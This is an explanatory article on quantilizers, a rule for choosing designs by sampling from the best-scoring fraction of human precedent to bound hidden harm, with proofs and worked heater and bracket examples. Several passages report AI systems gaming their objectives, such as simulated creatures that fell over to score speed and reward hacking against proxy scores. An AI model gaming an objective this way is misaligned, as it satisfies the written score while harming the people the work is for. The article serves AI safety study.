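# Quantilizers and the limit they place on harm when designs are drawn from human precedent

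## Choosing designs by score, and the alternative of sampling from the best fraction

A quantilizer takes the options a trusted source would produce, ranks them by a score, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Taylor intended it as a safer substitute for maximizing, or always taking the option with the highest score. The proposal was mostly about AI systems that choose actions, but the same procedure works for a program that searches for a good bracket or drug molecule. The natural trusted source is then the stock of designs that human engineers have already made.

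The reason to pass over the best-scoring design is that scores are incomplete. A score is the written objective that a search is designed to increase, such as strength per kilogram. No engineer writes down everything that matters about a product, and some of what is left out affects the safety of the people who will stand under it or plug it in. Hidden harm is harm to people that the score does not measure. Every design has some amount of it, which may be zero.

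### What maximizing does to the properties a score omits

Truss topology design is an example from structural engineering. A truss is a frame of thin bars that meet at joints, like the side of a railway bridge. The engineer fixes the positions of the joints, the total volume of material and the loads that the frame must carry. A computer then works out how thick to make each bar and which bars to leave out. The score is stiffness under the listed loads. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, worked through a case with six joints, two of them anchored, and a single listed load. The stiffest frame for that load was "completely unstable". One bar could swing freely about its joint, so even a tiny push on its far end would fold it unless the push was exactly horizontal. The computation was correct, but the list of loads included no such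 push, so resisting it added nothing to the score.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also optimized three small towers for a twisting load and then measured compliance, which is roughly how far a frame gives way. Stray forces of up to a tenth of the listed load raised the worst-case compliance by a factor of between 2.7 and 12, and stray forces of three tenths raised it by a factor of between 25 and 110. The weakness was in the horizontal bars at the top, which in the smallest tower had received 0.0012 percent of the material. When they included stray forces in the score and ran the search again, those bars received about 0.1 percent, and the towers became at most 0.3 percent more compliant under the original load. Maximizing the first score had therefore removed a margin of safety that would have barely affected performance under that load.

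Safety required a larger sacrifice in stiffness for towers with several listed loads, where the robust versions were 9 to 56 percent more compliant under those loads. The repair also depended on somebody thinking of stray forces. Irastorza-Valera and Saucedo-Mora (2025), in *Probabilistic combination of loads in topology optimization designs via cumulative damage criteria*, criticize the wider family of such methods for traditionally assuming fixed, known loads, which leaves out vibration, fatigue and permanent deformation of the metal.

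*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, restates a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that gives a general reason to expect this pattern. The theorem assumes that each design can be described by a list of numbers, one per property, and that each property has a floor below which it cannot fall. It also assumes that raising any property uses up part of a limited budget of material, money or weight, and that the score rises with every property it includes and leaves out the others. Under these assumptions, the highest-scoring design has every omitted property at its floor. If one were above its floor, the designer could lower it a little without changing the score, then use the savings to raise a property that the score includes. That would raise the score, so the original design could not have been the highest-scoring one.

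The theorem alone does not show that anyone is harmed, because an ignored property may not matter much, or its minimum may be tolerable. Neth gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Neither good can be negative, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and the score counts only x. Maximizing the score drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, but a slight gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4.

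Neth's condition for a loss is that some ignored property is now above its floor, and that every feasible option with that property at its floor is worse than the present state. The safety of household products seems to meet this condition easily. A heater with no electrical insulation is worse than the heaters already on sale, however well it heats. But the theorem concerns the end point of a search, and a weak search may stop well before it, so the danger should grow as searches get stronger.

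Experience with AI systems supports the same conclusion. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast but got their speed by growing large legs and falling over. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent survey of such cases, concludes that most objectives have loopholes and that the problem can arise in any system that maximizes an objective. It advises distrust of a new objective even after extensive testing. Human engineers work from incomplete objectives too, but they also draw on a great deal of unwritten knowledge. In software engineering, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) attributes part of the gap between people and AI agents to engineering "common sense" built up over decades of practice, and adds that agents try out candidates orders of magnitude faster than people do. If that unwritten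 knowledge has shaped the designs people make, staying close to those designs is a way to use it without spelling it out.

### Taylor's proposal

Taylor came to the idea through a physical design problem. The post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which was online by July 2015, describes a machine that can assemble burritos atom by atom and has scans of burritos that people made. Its owner wants another burrito. Asking for something close to the examples would not work because, as a commenter pointed out, the vast majority of the atomic arrangements nearest to a given burrito would be toxic. Taylor suggested training a generative model, a learned program that produces new examples resembling those it has seen, and printing a sample from it.

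Problems arise when the owner wants something more particular than a typical burrito, or when the machine can print only some of them. If the owner restricts the draw to a subset in which every burrito is dangerous, the machine will print a dangerous one every time, however rare such burritos were originally. Taylor therefore looked for a measure of how far a way of choosing departs from the human one, and settled on the largest likelihood ratio between the two. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a design is under one distribution than under another. If no burrito is much more probable than it was among human-made ones, then dangerous burritos are not much more probable either.

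The quantilizer turns this measure into a rule for choosing. Taylor posted about the rule on 28 September 2015, according to the topic page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the later discussion took place. Taylor then set out the full proposal in a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A follow-up to the post, *Another view of quantilizers* (January 2016), connects the rule to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Taylor gives the example of a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, those with higher output tend to be more useful to the owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is probably bad for the owner's other values. On this reading, the score is an estimate of what people want.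 It is accurate on average over the options they normally produce, but may be wildly wrong about options they hardly ever produce.

A quantilizer takes in a base distribution, a score and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives the probability with which each design would come up if one imitated the trusted source and did no optimizing. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Sort the designs by score, highest first.
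2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one design from what remains, with chances in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

The quantilizer outputs a single design. If P(x) is the base probability of design x, the quantilizer's probability is Q(x) = P(x)/q for designs above the cut-off and 0 for designs below it. A design that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. A smaller q means stronger selection. No design becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was, so expected hidden harm cannot exceed 1/q times its average under the base distribution. The factor 1/q is called the quantilizer's harm multiplier.

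In *New paper*, its announcement of the paper, MIRI likened a quantilizer to a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the source. As q shrinks towards 0, it comes to pick the best-scoring design, but Carey stresses that it still maximizes only over designs to which the base distribution gives some probability.

### A catalogue of heaters

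In an invented example, human engineers design five kinds of space heater, A to E. A sixth kind, F, is physically possible, but no one has ever designed one. The score is the heat delivered per unit of cost. The score doesn't include injuries, so the hidden harm of each kind is its probability of seriously injuring someone in use.

| Kind | Share of human designs | Score | Probability of a serious injury |
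|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 15% | 3 | 0.001 |
| D | 4% | 4 | 0.01 |
| E | 1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| F | 0% | 9 | 1 |

The second column is the base distribution. The expected value of a quantity is its average over many draws, found by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results. Under the base distribution, the expected hidden harm is 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00255. This is the base rate of harm: imitating human engineers would lead to about 2.6 serious injuries per thousand heaters.

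Now take a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Starting from the top of the ranking, F contributes nothing, because its share is zero. E contributes 1 percentage point and D another 4, and the remaining 5 points come out of C's 15. Dividing each by 0.1 gives a draw that is E 10 percent of the time, D 40 percent and C 50 percent. The "top tenth" is thus a tenth of the probability, whatever number of kinds that happens to include. Other values of q work in the same way:

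| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E | F | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1 (imitation) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Maximizer over all possible heaters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9 |

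The maximizer picks F, the heater that always injures someone. A quantilizer on the human base cannot pick F at any q, because F's share of the base is zero, and zero divided by q is still zero. The older idea of satisficing, which means accepting any option whose score clears some threshold, doesn't give this protection. F clears every threshold that a human design could clear, so a satisficer could choose it. MIRI presented quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise. The added precision excludes F here, because a quantilizer chooses among the good-enough options in the same proportions as people would.

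F also shows why designs that humans never make must be excluded completely. The base rate of 0.00255 would be the same if F burned down a whole street, because F has no weight in the average. The average harm of human designs therefore gives no upper bound on the harm from a design that humans never make. Carey proves the corresponding result for AI agents that learn from demonstrations. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, there is no limit to how badly the strategy might turn out.

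In a February 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey called the idea "one of the best innovations in AI safety so far" and regretted how little attention it had received. LessWrong's topic page, however, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Which view is more accurate for physical designs depends on two questions.

One question is whether the human base is safe enough to select from. Kind E makes up only 1 percent of human designs but accounts for nearly four fifths of the expected injuries (0.002 of the base rate of 0.00255). It is also the highest-scoring kind that people make, so a small q concentrates sampling on it.

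The other is whether anyone can sample from the human base faithfully. Nobody has the base distribution itself, only design records (stored collections of human designs, such as archives of computer-aided design files, patent files and databases of chemical compounds) and generative models trained on them. The idealized learning method in Taylor's burrito example never assigns a probability of exactly zero to anything. A model with that property would give kind F some small probability where human engineers gave it none, and F would then come first in the ranking the quantilizer draws from.

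## Why expected harm is at most 1/q times the base rate

To get the limit on expected harm, we multiply the cap on each design's probability by that design's hidden harm and add up the results. The proof doesn't depend on knowing which designs are harmful, so the limit also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

### The proof

Let h(x) be the hidden harm of design x, and let P(x) and Q(x) again be its probabilities under the base distribution and the quantilizer. Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q holds by definition for designs above or below the cut-off. Only a design that straddles the cut-off needs an argument, because the quantilizer keeps just part of its base probability.

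Carey gives this argument for the design at the cut-off. Let a be the total base probability of the designs above the cut-off. After division by q, those designs have a/q of the draw, which leaves (q − a)/q for the design at the cut-off. The running total reaches q at that design, so its base probability P(x) must be at least q − a. Its share of the draw is therefore at most P(x)/q, the same limit that applies to every other design. At q = 0.1, for example, Heater C's share is 50 percent, well below its limit of 0.15/0.1, or 150 percent.

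Several designs may tie at the cut-off. Carey puts them in an arbitrary order and continues down the list. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead uses a formula that treats them alike. If a is the total base probability of the designs scoring above the cut-off and b is that of the tied designs, each tied design keeps the fraction (q − a)/b of its base probability. That fraction is at most 1, because a + b is at least q, so the ceiling still holds.

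Suppose heater C comes in two versions with the same score, C1 with 10 percent of human designs and C2 with 5 percent. At q = 0.1 the formula keeps a third of each, so C1 gets 33 percent of the draw and C2 gets 17 percent. An ordering that puts C2 first gives it all 50 percent of the draw left for C, which is ten times its base share and equal to the ceiling. It would be a mistake to give the whole remainder to a tied design so rare that it would exceed the ceiling. A version with a base share of 0.1 percent, for example, would become 500 times as probable if it received all 50 percent.

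Every design now satisfies Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q. Hidden harm is zero or more, so multiplying both sides by h(x) preserves the inequality. Adding up over all designs gives

Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the right side is 1/q times the base rate. The proof does not extend to hidden benefits, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. For designs whose dimensions vary continuously, the same proof works if one compares the probabilities of sets of designs instead of single designs.

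The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer picks designs with any particular property. Let h(x) be 1 if heater x contains asbestos and 0 otherwise. Expected harm is then the probability of drawing a heater with asbestos. If 1 percent of human designs contain asbestos, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws such a design at most 10 percent of the time.

### How close the harm comes to the limit

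For the catalogue of heaters, whose base rate is 0.00255, the figures are as follows.

| q | Draw | Expected hidden harm | Limit (0.00255/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as human designs | 0.00255 | 0.00255 |
| 0.2 | 75% C, 20% D, 5% E | 0.01275 | 0.01275 |
| 0.1 | 50% C, 40% D, 10% E | 0.0245 | 0.0255 |
| 0.05 | 80% D, 20% E | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 100% E | 0.2 | 0.255 |

At q = 0.2 the expected harm is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01275, exactly five times the base rate, because the quantilizer discards only A and B, which never hurt anyone, and makes every dangerous heater five times as probable. At q = 0.05 it also discards C, which contributed 0.00015 to the base rate. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 0.003, which is the difference between the limit of 0.051 and the expected harm of 0.048. In general, expected harm equals the limit unless some of the harm lies in the designs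 that the quantilizer discards, in which case it is lower.

The limit is thus the lowest that anyone can prove from the base rate alone, but the actual harm can be lower. Suppose instead that heater A injured people with probability 0.0051 and the other human designs were harmless. The base rate would still be 0.00255, and the limit at q = 0.2 would still be 0.01275. But the quantilizer would never draw A, so the actual harm would be zero. Selecting for score reduces harm when the higher-scoring designs are also safer.

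Someone who knows how harm varies across the base can get a tighter bound from Expected Shortfall, a standard measure in finance. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) shows that it equals the largest expected loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as probable. The calculation is the same as the quantilizer's, including how it splits the outcome at the boundary. With hidden harm in place of loss and q in place of α, it gives the largest expected harm possible under any rule with a multiplier of 1/q. For the heaters at q = 0.01, that is 0.2, compared with 0.255 from the base rate alone. The quantilizer reaches this maximum at every q in the table because the highest-scoring heaters that people make are also the most dangerous.

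A very small q makes the limit useless. When q is below 0.00255, the limit of 0.00255/q is greater than 1, and the probability of an injury can never exceed 1 anyway. In this small catalogue the true multiplier stops growing at 100, because by then E is chosen every time. In an archive of a million designs, each with a tiny share, the multiplier could keep growing well past 100.

### No rule with the same guarantee scores higher

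Other rules also keep expected harm within 1/q times the base rate. Imitation does, and so would a rule that drew from the worst-scoring tenth of designs at q = 0.1. Taylor showed that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all the rules with this guarantee.

Suppose an engineer proposes another rule, which picks design x with probability S(x), and promises that expected harm will be at most 1/q times the base rate for every harm function. Then S(x) can't exceed P(x)/q for any design. If it did for some design z, the harm function could be h(z) = 1/P(z) and zero for every other design. The base rate of harm would then be P(z) × 1/P(z) = 1, and the expected harm under the engineer's rule would be S(z)/P(z), which is more than 1/q, so the promise would be broken. If P(z) is zero, setting h(z) = 1 also breaks the promise, because the base rate is then zero and the rule's expected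 harm is not.

Every rule with the guarantee therefore faces the same ceilings. The quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under them by giving the best-scoring design its full P(x)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other allocation gives probability to some design while a better one is still below its ceiling, so moving probability to the better design would raise the expected score. At q = 0.1 the ceilings are 0 for F, 10 percent for E, 40 percent for D and 150 percent for C, so C gets the remaining 50 percent.

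A quantilizer can do much better than simpler compromises. For example, one rule tosses a coin and either imitates human engineers or builds E, the best-scoring human design. Its expected score is 3.38, lower than the 3.6 of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It builds E 50.5 percent of the time, so its harm multiplier is 50.5 instead of 10, and its expected harm is about 0.101 instead of 0.0245.

*When to use quantilization* considers another compromise, choosing the single design with the best combination of a high score and a high base probability. If the rule adds the natural logarithm of P(x) to the score, it always picks C, making C 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as probable as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer with the same multiplier (q = 0.15) has an expected score of 3.4, compared with 3 for C. Carey's main complaint is that such rules always choose the same option. When dimensions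 vary continuously, any single design normally has a base probability of zero, so a rule that always chooses one has no limit on its harm.

The theorem compares guaranteed limits on harm, and a rule with a worse guarantee can still cause less actual harm. Always building C would injure one user in a thousand, which is better than imitating human engineers, while the quantilizer with q = 0.15 would injure about 17 in a thousand. Anyone who knew the injury rates of the designs in the catalogue might sensibly choose C. The quantilizer is the best rule for someone who doesn't know those rates and wants a limit on expected harm that holds whatever they are.

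### The score as an estimate that is accurate on average

Taylor's follow-up derives the same rule without reference to a harm limit, treating the score as an estimate of what people want. Let g(x) be the score of a design x and f(x) its true value. Nobody knows f, but the average error |g(x) − f(x)| under the base distribution is at most k. The task is to find a rule that does well even if an opponent chooses f, within that bound, to make the outcome as bad as possible.

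The opponent has no reason to make any design better than its score, so every error will be an overestimate. The difference g(x) − f(x) is then zero or more and averages at most k, like a hidden harm with base rate k. The opponent's best move is to put all the error on a design with the highest likelihood ratio between the rule and the base. If that ratio is t, the rule loses kt on average. A rule can therefore guarantee its expected score minus kt, and for any given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score.

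This also explains why the quantilizer draws at random in the base proportions. Every design above the cut-off then has the same likelihood ratio, so the opponent gains nothing by targeting one over another. If the quantilizer favoured one of these designs, that design would be a better target.

Choosing q means trading off the expected score against a deduction of k/q. Suppose k = 0.1, meaning the heaters' scores are wrong by 0.1 on average across human designs.

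| q | Expected score | Deduction (0.1/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The best choice is q = 0.2. If the average error were halved to 0.05, the best choice would be q = 0.05, with a guaranteed value of 3.2. Plain imitation would be best if the average error were above 0.76, and above 1.76 even imitation could be worse than not acting. Taylor's version of the problem includes the option of not acting, and the rule selects it in that case. *When to use quantilization* describes the situation that favours a quantilizer as a "sweet spot" of options that are fairly common but much better than average. If the scores of human designs barely differ, selecting among them gains little. Taking the best-scoring design that people make is safe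 if k is zero.

Nobody rearranges a heater's faults to defeat its engineer, but one defence of planning for an opponent is that a search for high scores has a similar effect. The score is the true value plus an error, so a strong search tends to favour designs with large errors. The assumption is still pessimistic. An engineer who knew how the errors were distributed could calculate which percentile of the ranking had the highest average true value and build a design from there. However, the answer can be sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee requires knowing only the average error.

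*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same approach to training AI systems, with a different assumption about the error. It assumes that the score correlates with the true objective and trains a system against the worst objective consistent with that. In each round, the method trains a second model to tell two sources of behaviour apart, which gives an estimate of a likelihood ratio for the system's behaviour. It uses this ratio to construct the worst-case objective, then adjusts the system to do better on it. The paper's theorem is weaker than Taylor's optimality result because it shows only that training approaches a point where small adjustments bring no further improvement, and that point may not be the best overall.

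### What the guarantee covers

The limit applies to the average harm over many draws, and it is relative to the base rate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates its appeal with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, without having to inspect or trust any particular one. In a heap of a thousand, the risk is one in a thousand. Picking at random from the ten largest can raise the risk to one in ten, and the single largest apple may be the rotten one.

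The proof limits expected harm but doesn't make any individual design safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 draws heater E one time in twenty, and the owner then has a heater with a 20 percent chance of seriously injuring someone. The chosen design is therefore still worth testing before anyone builds it. The proof also doesn't limit how severe the worst case can be. If one human design in a million could burn down a street, a quantilizer could draw that design too, up to 1/q times as often.

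The absolute level of harm depends on the base. If human heaters injured one user in ten, the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be 1, which is no protection. *Embedded Agency* notes the practical difficulty that somebody has to estimate the average error of the base and decide how much risk to accept. It also warns that reducing q will appear to improve performance "while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure". In the heater example, as q falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the expected score rises from 3.3 to 5, which would look like steady progress to an engineer who watched only the score. But serious injuries also rise, from about 13 per thousand heaters to 200.

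### The objection that a quantilizer is only a weak optimizer

*Measuring Optimization Power* measures the strength of a search by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. A smaller fraction means a stronger search. The usual unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves the fraction. A quantilizer performs log2(1/q) bits of selection, so q = 0.5 is one bit, q = 0.1 is about 3.3 bits and q = 0.01 is about 6.6.

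In November 2021, a LessWrong contributor argued that a quantilizer with q = 1/2^n is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can only choose strategies it can write down in about n bits. The argument assumes a base distribution of random strategies, in which a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a probability of roughly 1/2^n.

The equivalence holds in both directions. The best n-bit strategy makes up about 1/2^n of the base, so a quantilizer that keeps roughly that fraction must do at least as well. Conversely, a standard pseudorandom generator can produce a long numbered list of samples from the base. About one in every 2^n samples belongs to the top 1/2^n, so the first one should appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Its number takes about n bits to write down, plus a constant for the generator. A perfect optimizer with that many bits can therefore specify a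 strategy as good as the quantilizer's. The contributor concluded that quantilizers were a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had mostly found that unsatisfactory.

The arithmetic seems right, and it also shows why the guarantee holds. The harm multiplier is 1/q, which is 2 raised to the number of bits of selection, so each extra bit doubles the limit on harm. A procedure that selected more strongly would have to make some designs more than 1/q times as probable as they are in the base distribution, and the optimality proof shows that it would then lose the guarantee.

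The conclusion that quantilizers fail also depends on the choice of base distribution. Almost every random arrangement of metal and wire is junk, so a quantilizer over random arrangements would need an extremely small q to produce a working heater, and its multiplier, 1/q, would be enormous. Most human designs already work, so a quantilizer over them can use a larger q. A commenter on the post made this point with a quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of human attempts at a task, which amounts to an imitator of humans plus an optimizer that can contribute only two bits of optimization.

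The heater example shows how much the base matters when the number of bits is the same. Three bits can specify any of the six kinds in the catalogue, so a perfect optimizer with three bits of output would choose F, which injures someone every time. A quantilizer that applies three bits of selection to human designs has q = 1/8. It draws C 60 percent of the time, D 32 percent and E 8 percent, and its expected harm is 0.0198.

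*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want. It also proves that, however small the number of bits, some objective with that many bits lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present level of performance. These results suggest that limiting optimization can make an incomplete score worth using. They do not supply a value of q, because their bits measure information about what people want, whereas a quantilizer's bits measure how hard it selects.

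The objection is right that a quantilizer can miss good designs. If a seventh heater scored 9 and was perfectly safe, but no human engineer would have designed it, a quantilizer with a human base distribution could not choose it at any q.

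## Hidden benefits, rare catastrophes and linked choices

The proof that expected harm stays within 1/q times the base rate relies on hidden harm never being negative. But designs also have benefits that the score omits, and a quantilizer can lose these while increasing the expected harm.

### Benefits that the score omits

Carey splits the true value of a design into its score and a hidden value, which is positive for an unmeasured benefit and negative for an unmeasured harm. Carey assumes only that the hidden value averages at least −k over human designs, and compares methods of choosing a design by their guarantees, meaning the lowest expected true value each method could have under this assumption. The best method depends on how high or low a single design's hidden value could be.

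| Hidden value of any one design | Best guarantee | Size of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | A quantilizer | Expected score − (k + (1 − q)c)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever gives more | Highest score − c, or average human score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Average human score − k |

In the first case, the earlier proof still works if we measure how far each design falls short of c. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + c over human designs, so under a quantilizer it averages at most (k + c)/q. When c is zero, this is the guarantee from the previous section, where the best q for the heaters was 0.2 with k = 0.1. A higher ceiling favours weaker selection, because larger benefits could hide larger losses in the human average. The best q for the heaters rises to 0.5 once c exceeds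 0.16, and once c exceeds 0.66, plain imitation has the best guarantee.

The quantilizer loses its advantage when benefits have no upper limit, even if losses do. At q = 0.1 it never draws heaters A or B, whose hidden benefits could be large enough to keep the human average respectable even if every other heater had the worst possible hidden value, −c. The quantilizer can therefore guarantee only its expected score minus c. A maximizer also loses c, but from a higher score. With k = 0.1 and c = 2, imitation guarantees 1.66, the quantilizer guarantees 1.6, and building heater F guarantees 7. With c = 10 the figures are 1.66, −6.4 and −1, so imitation is best. Mixing imitation with maximizing doesn't help, because the mixture's guarantee is a weighted average of their two guarantees. The perverse-looking recommendation to build F when c = 2 follows from the assumption that F's hidden loss can't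 exceed 2, which nobody should believe of a heater that always injures someone.

If hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, any departure from imitation can be disastrous. It must make some design more probable and another less probable, and the first may have a huge hidden loss that the second's benefit offsets in the human average. At q = 0.1, for example, the probability of heater E rises from 1 percent to 10 percent and that of heater A falls from 50 percent to zero. If E has a hidden loss of 1,000 and A a hidden benefit of 20, the two cancel exactly in the human average, but the quantilizer's expected hidden value is −100. Scaling up both numbers in the same proportion can make this expected loss arbitrarily large.

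In 2015, Taylor raised a worry about AI systems that choose actions. Ordinary human actions may have large unforeseen consequences, some very good and some very bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer might preserve most of the harm but not the benefit. MIRI acknowledged the problem when it announced Taylor's paper, and Taylor left open how serious it is in practice.

In engineering, the benefit might come from spare material. Suppose that 90 percent of the brackets engineers design are thicker than the specified load requires, and the other 10 percent are slim. The score is strength per kilogram, which favours the slim ones. The extra thickness also lets a bracket survive more vibration before it cracks. Nobody requested this, but it saves the owner $5 per bracket in replacements. One slim bracket in a hundred cracks and injures someone at a cost of $4,500, which averages $45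 per slim bracket. Across all human designs, the average benefit and the average harm are both $4.50 per bracket, so hidden value averages zero.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only slim brackets, and the average hidden value falls from zero to −$45. Ten times zero is zero, so a limit based on average net value would have missed this loss. Injuries rise from one per thousand brackets to one per hundred, the full tenfold increase that the proof allows. The limit on injuries holds because the number of injuries can't fall below zero, whatever other benefits the brackets have. An engineer can avoid the mistake by averaging the harms without subtracting benefits. Here the average harm is $4.50, and ten times that is $45, the correct limit on the net loss.

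Some products prevent injuries from other causes, so the net number of injuries they cause could be negative. For example, a heater with a built-in smoke alarm could save people from fires that start elsewhere in the house. Counting every injury in homes with such a heater avoids negative numbers, but it adds accidents unrelated to heaters to the base rate, which makes the limit looser.

### Harm that comes mostly from rare designs

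Even when every hidden effect is a harm, a few rare designs can raise the average harm so much that the limit is no longer useful. Suppose that one human heater design in a million has a flaw that would burn down a district and injure 10,000 people. The flaw adds 0.01 injuries per heater to the base rate, about four times as much as the 0.00255 from all other causes. At q = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.255 to 1.255 injuries per heater. No manufacturer could accept that, although the chance of drawing the flawed design is at most one in 10,000. The flaw would also be easy to miss, because an engineer who examined 10,000 human designs would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

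A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls off slowly. If accidents ten times as severe are only ten times as rare, each tenfold step in severity adds the same amount to the average harm. The average then depends mainly on how severe the worst accident can be. If severity has no maximum, the average is infinite, and so is the limit on the quantilizer's expected harm.

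A different inequality gives a tighter limit when the harm is less extreme. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies how to select among a language model's answers using an imperfect score. Part of its bound depends on the score's root-mean-square error over the base distribution, multiplied by a measure of how far the selection departs from that distribution. For a quantilizer, this multiplier is at most 1/√q, because the squared likelihood ratio averages at most 1/q over the base distribution.

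The same inequality applies to hidden harm. For the original catalogue, the root-mean-square harm is 0.0201, so the limit at q = 0.01 is 0.201. That is very close to the actual harm of 0.2 and lower than the base-rate limit of 0.255. At q = 0.1, however, the limit is 0.064, which is higher than the base-rate limit of 0.0255. Squaring also gives more weight to rare disasters. The flaw that burns down a district raises the root-mean-square harm to 10, and the limit at q = 0.01 to 100 injuries per heater.

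Heavy-tailed errors in the score cause a related failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed AI systems that learn to raise a score but are penalised for KL divergence from a base model, which is an average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best systems reach arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some systems reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the base model.

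A small calculation suggests why KL divergence, which is an average, is a weak safeguard. A rule that raises a one-in-a-million design to a probability of 1 percent makes it 10,000 times as probable, but the rule's KL divergence from the base is only about 0.08, using natural logarithms. A quantilizer that keeps exactly a tenth of the base has a KL divergence of 2.3, yet it can't give that design a probability above one in 100,000. If the design's score is greatly overestimated, the first rule will look excellent even though it almost always produces ordinary designs.

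### Where the harm lies in the ranking

How much harm a quantilizer picks up depends on which designs cause it. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong examined this by plotting options by score and hidden cost. In the case that suits a quantilizer, most options are mediocre and safe, a smaller group is better and still safe, and a very small group at the top is dangerous. A well-chosen q then draws mostly from the middle group. If q is too large, most draws are mediocre, as with the heaters at q = 0.5, where 60 percent of draws are heater B, which scores only 2. If q is too small, every draw is dangerous, as at q = 0.01, where every draw is heater E. Armstrong also considered the case where high scores come only with high costs. No value of q helps there, because the score itself is bad.

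Armstrong suggested a variant that keeps every option whose score is within a certain percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre options but is more likely to keep only dangerous ones. The variant has no fixed harm multiplier, because the options near the maximum might make up any fraction of the base. Among human heaters, where the highest score is 5, a 20 percent margin keeps D and E and gives a multiplier of 20, while a 10 percent margin keeps only E and gives a multiplier of 100.

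Armstrong thought the variant was most promising for tasks with a capped score and at least one safe solution that people could foresee, such as making a single paperclip with suitable steel and tools already at hand. A cap would also help with the heaters. If any score above 3 counted as 3, C, D and E would tie. Keeping all three in their human proportions would give a multiplier of 5, however narrow the margin.

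### Discarding the very highest scorers

If the danger lies in the highest-scoring options, a quantilizer could exclude them. Altair (2023), in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, proposed drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just taking the option at the 99th. One commenter agreed that this works if most of the disastrous risk comes from options scoring around the 99.99th percentile and the task, such as stacking blocks, needs only a 99th-percentile result. They were less hopeful about tasks such as curing cancer, which require something people would hardly ever do.

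Trimming works very well for the heaters. Suppose an engineer discards the top 1 percent of human designs, which is all of heater E, and keeps the next 10 percent. A design drawn from those has a 40 percent chance of being heater D and a 60 percent chance of being heater C.

| Rule | Expected score | Expected hidden harm | Limit from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10 percent | 3.6 | 0.0245 | 0.0255 |
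| Discard the top 1 percent, keep the next 10 percent | 3.4 | 0.0046 | 0.0255 |

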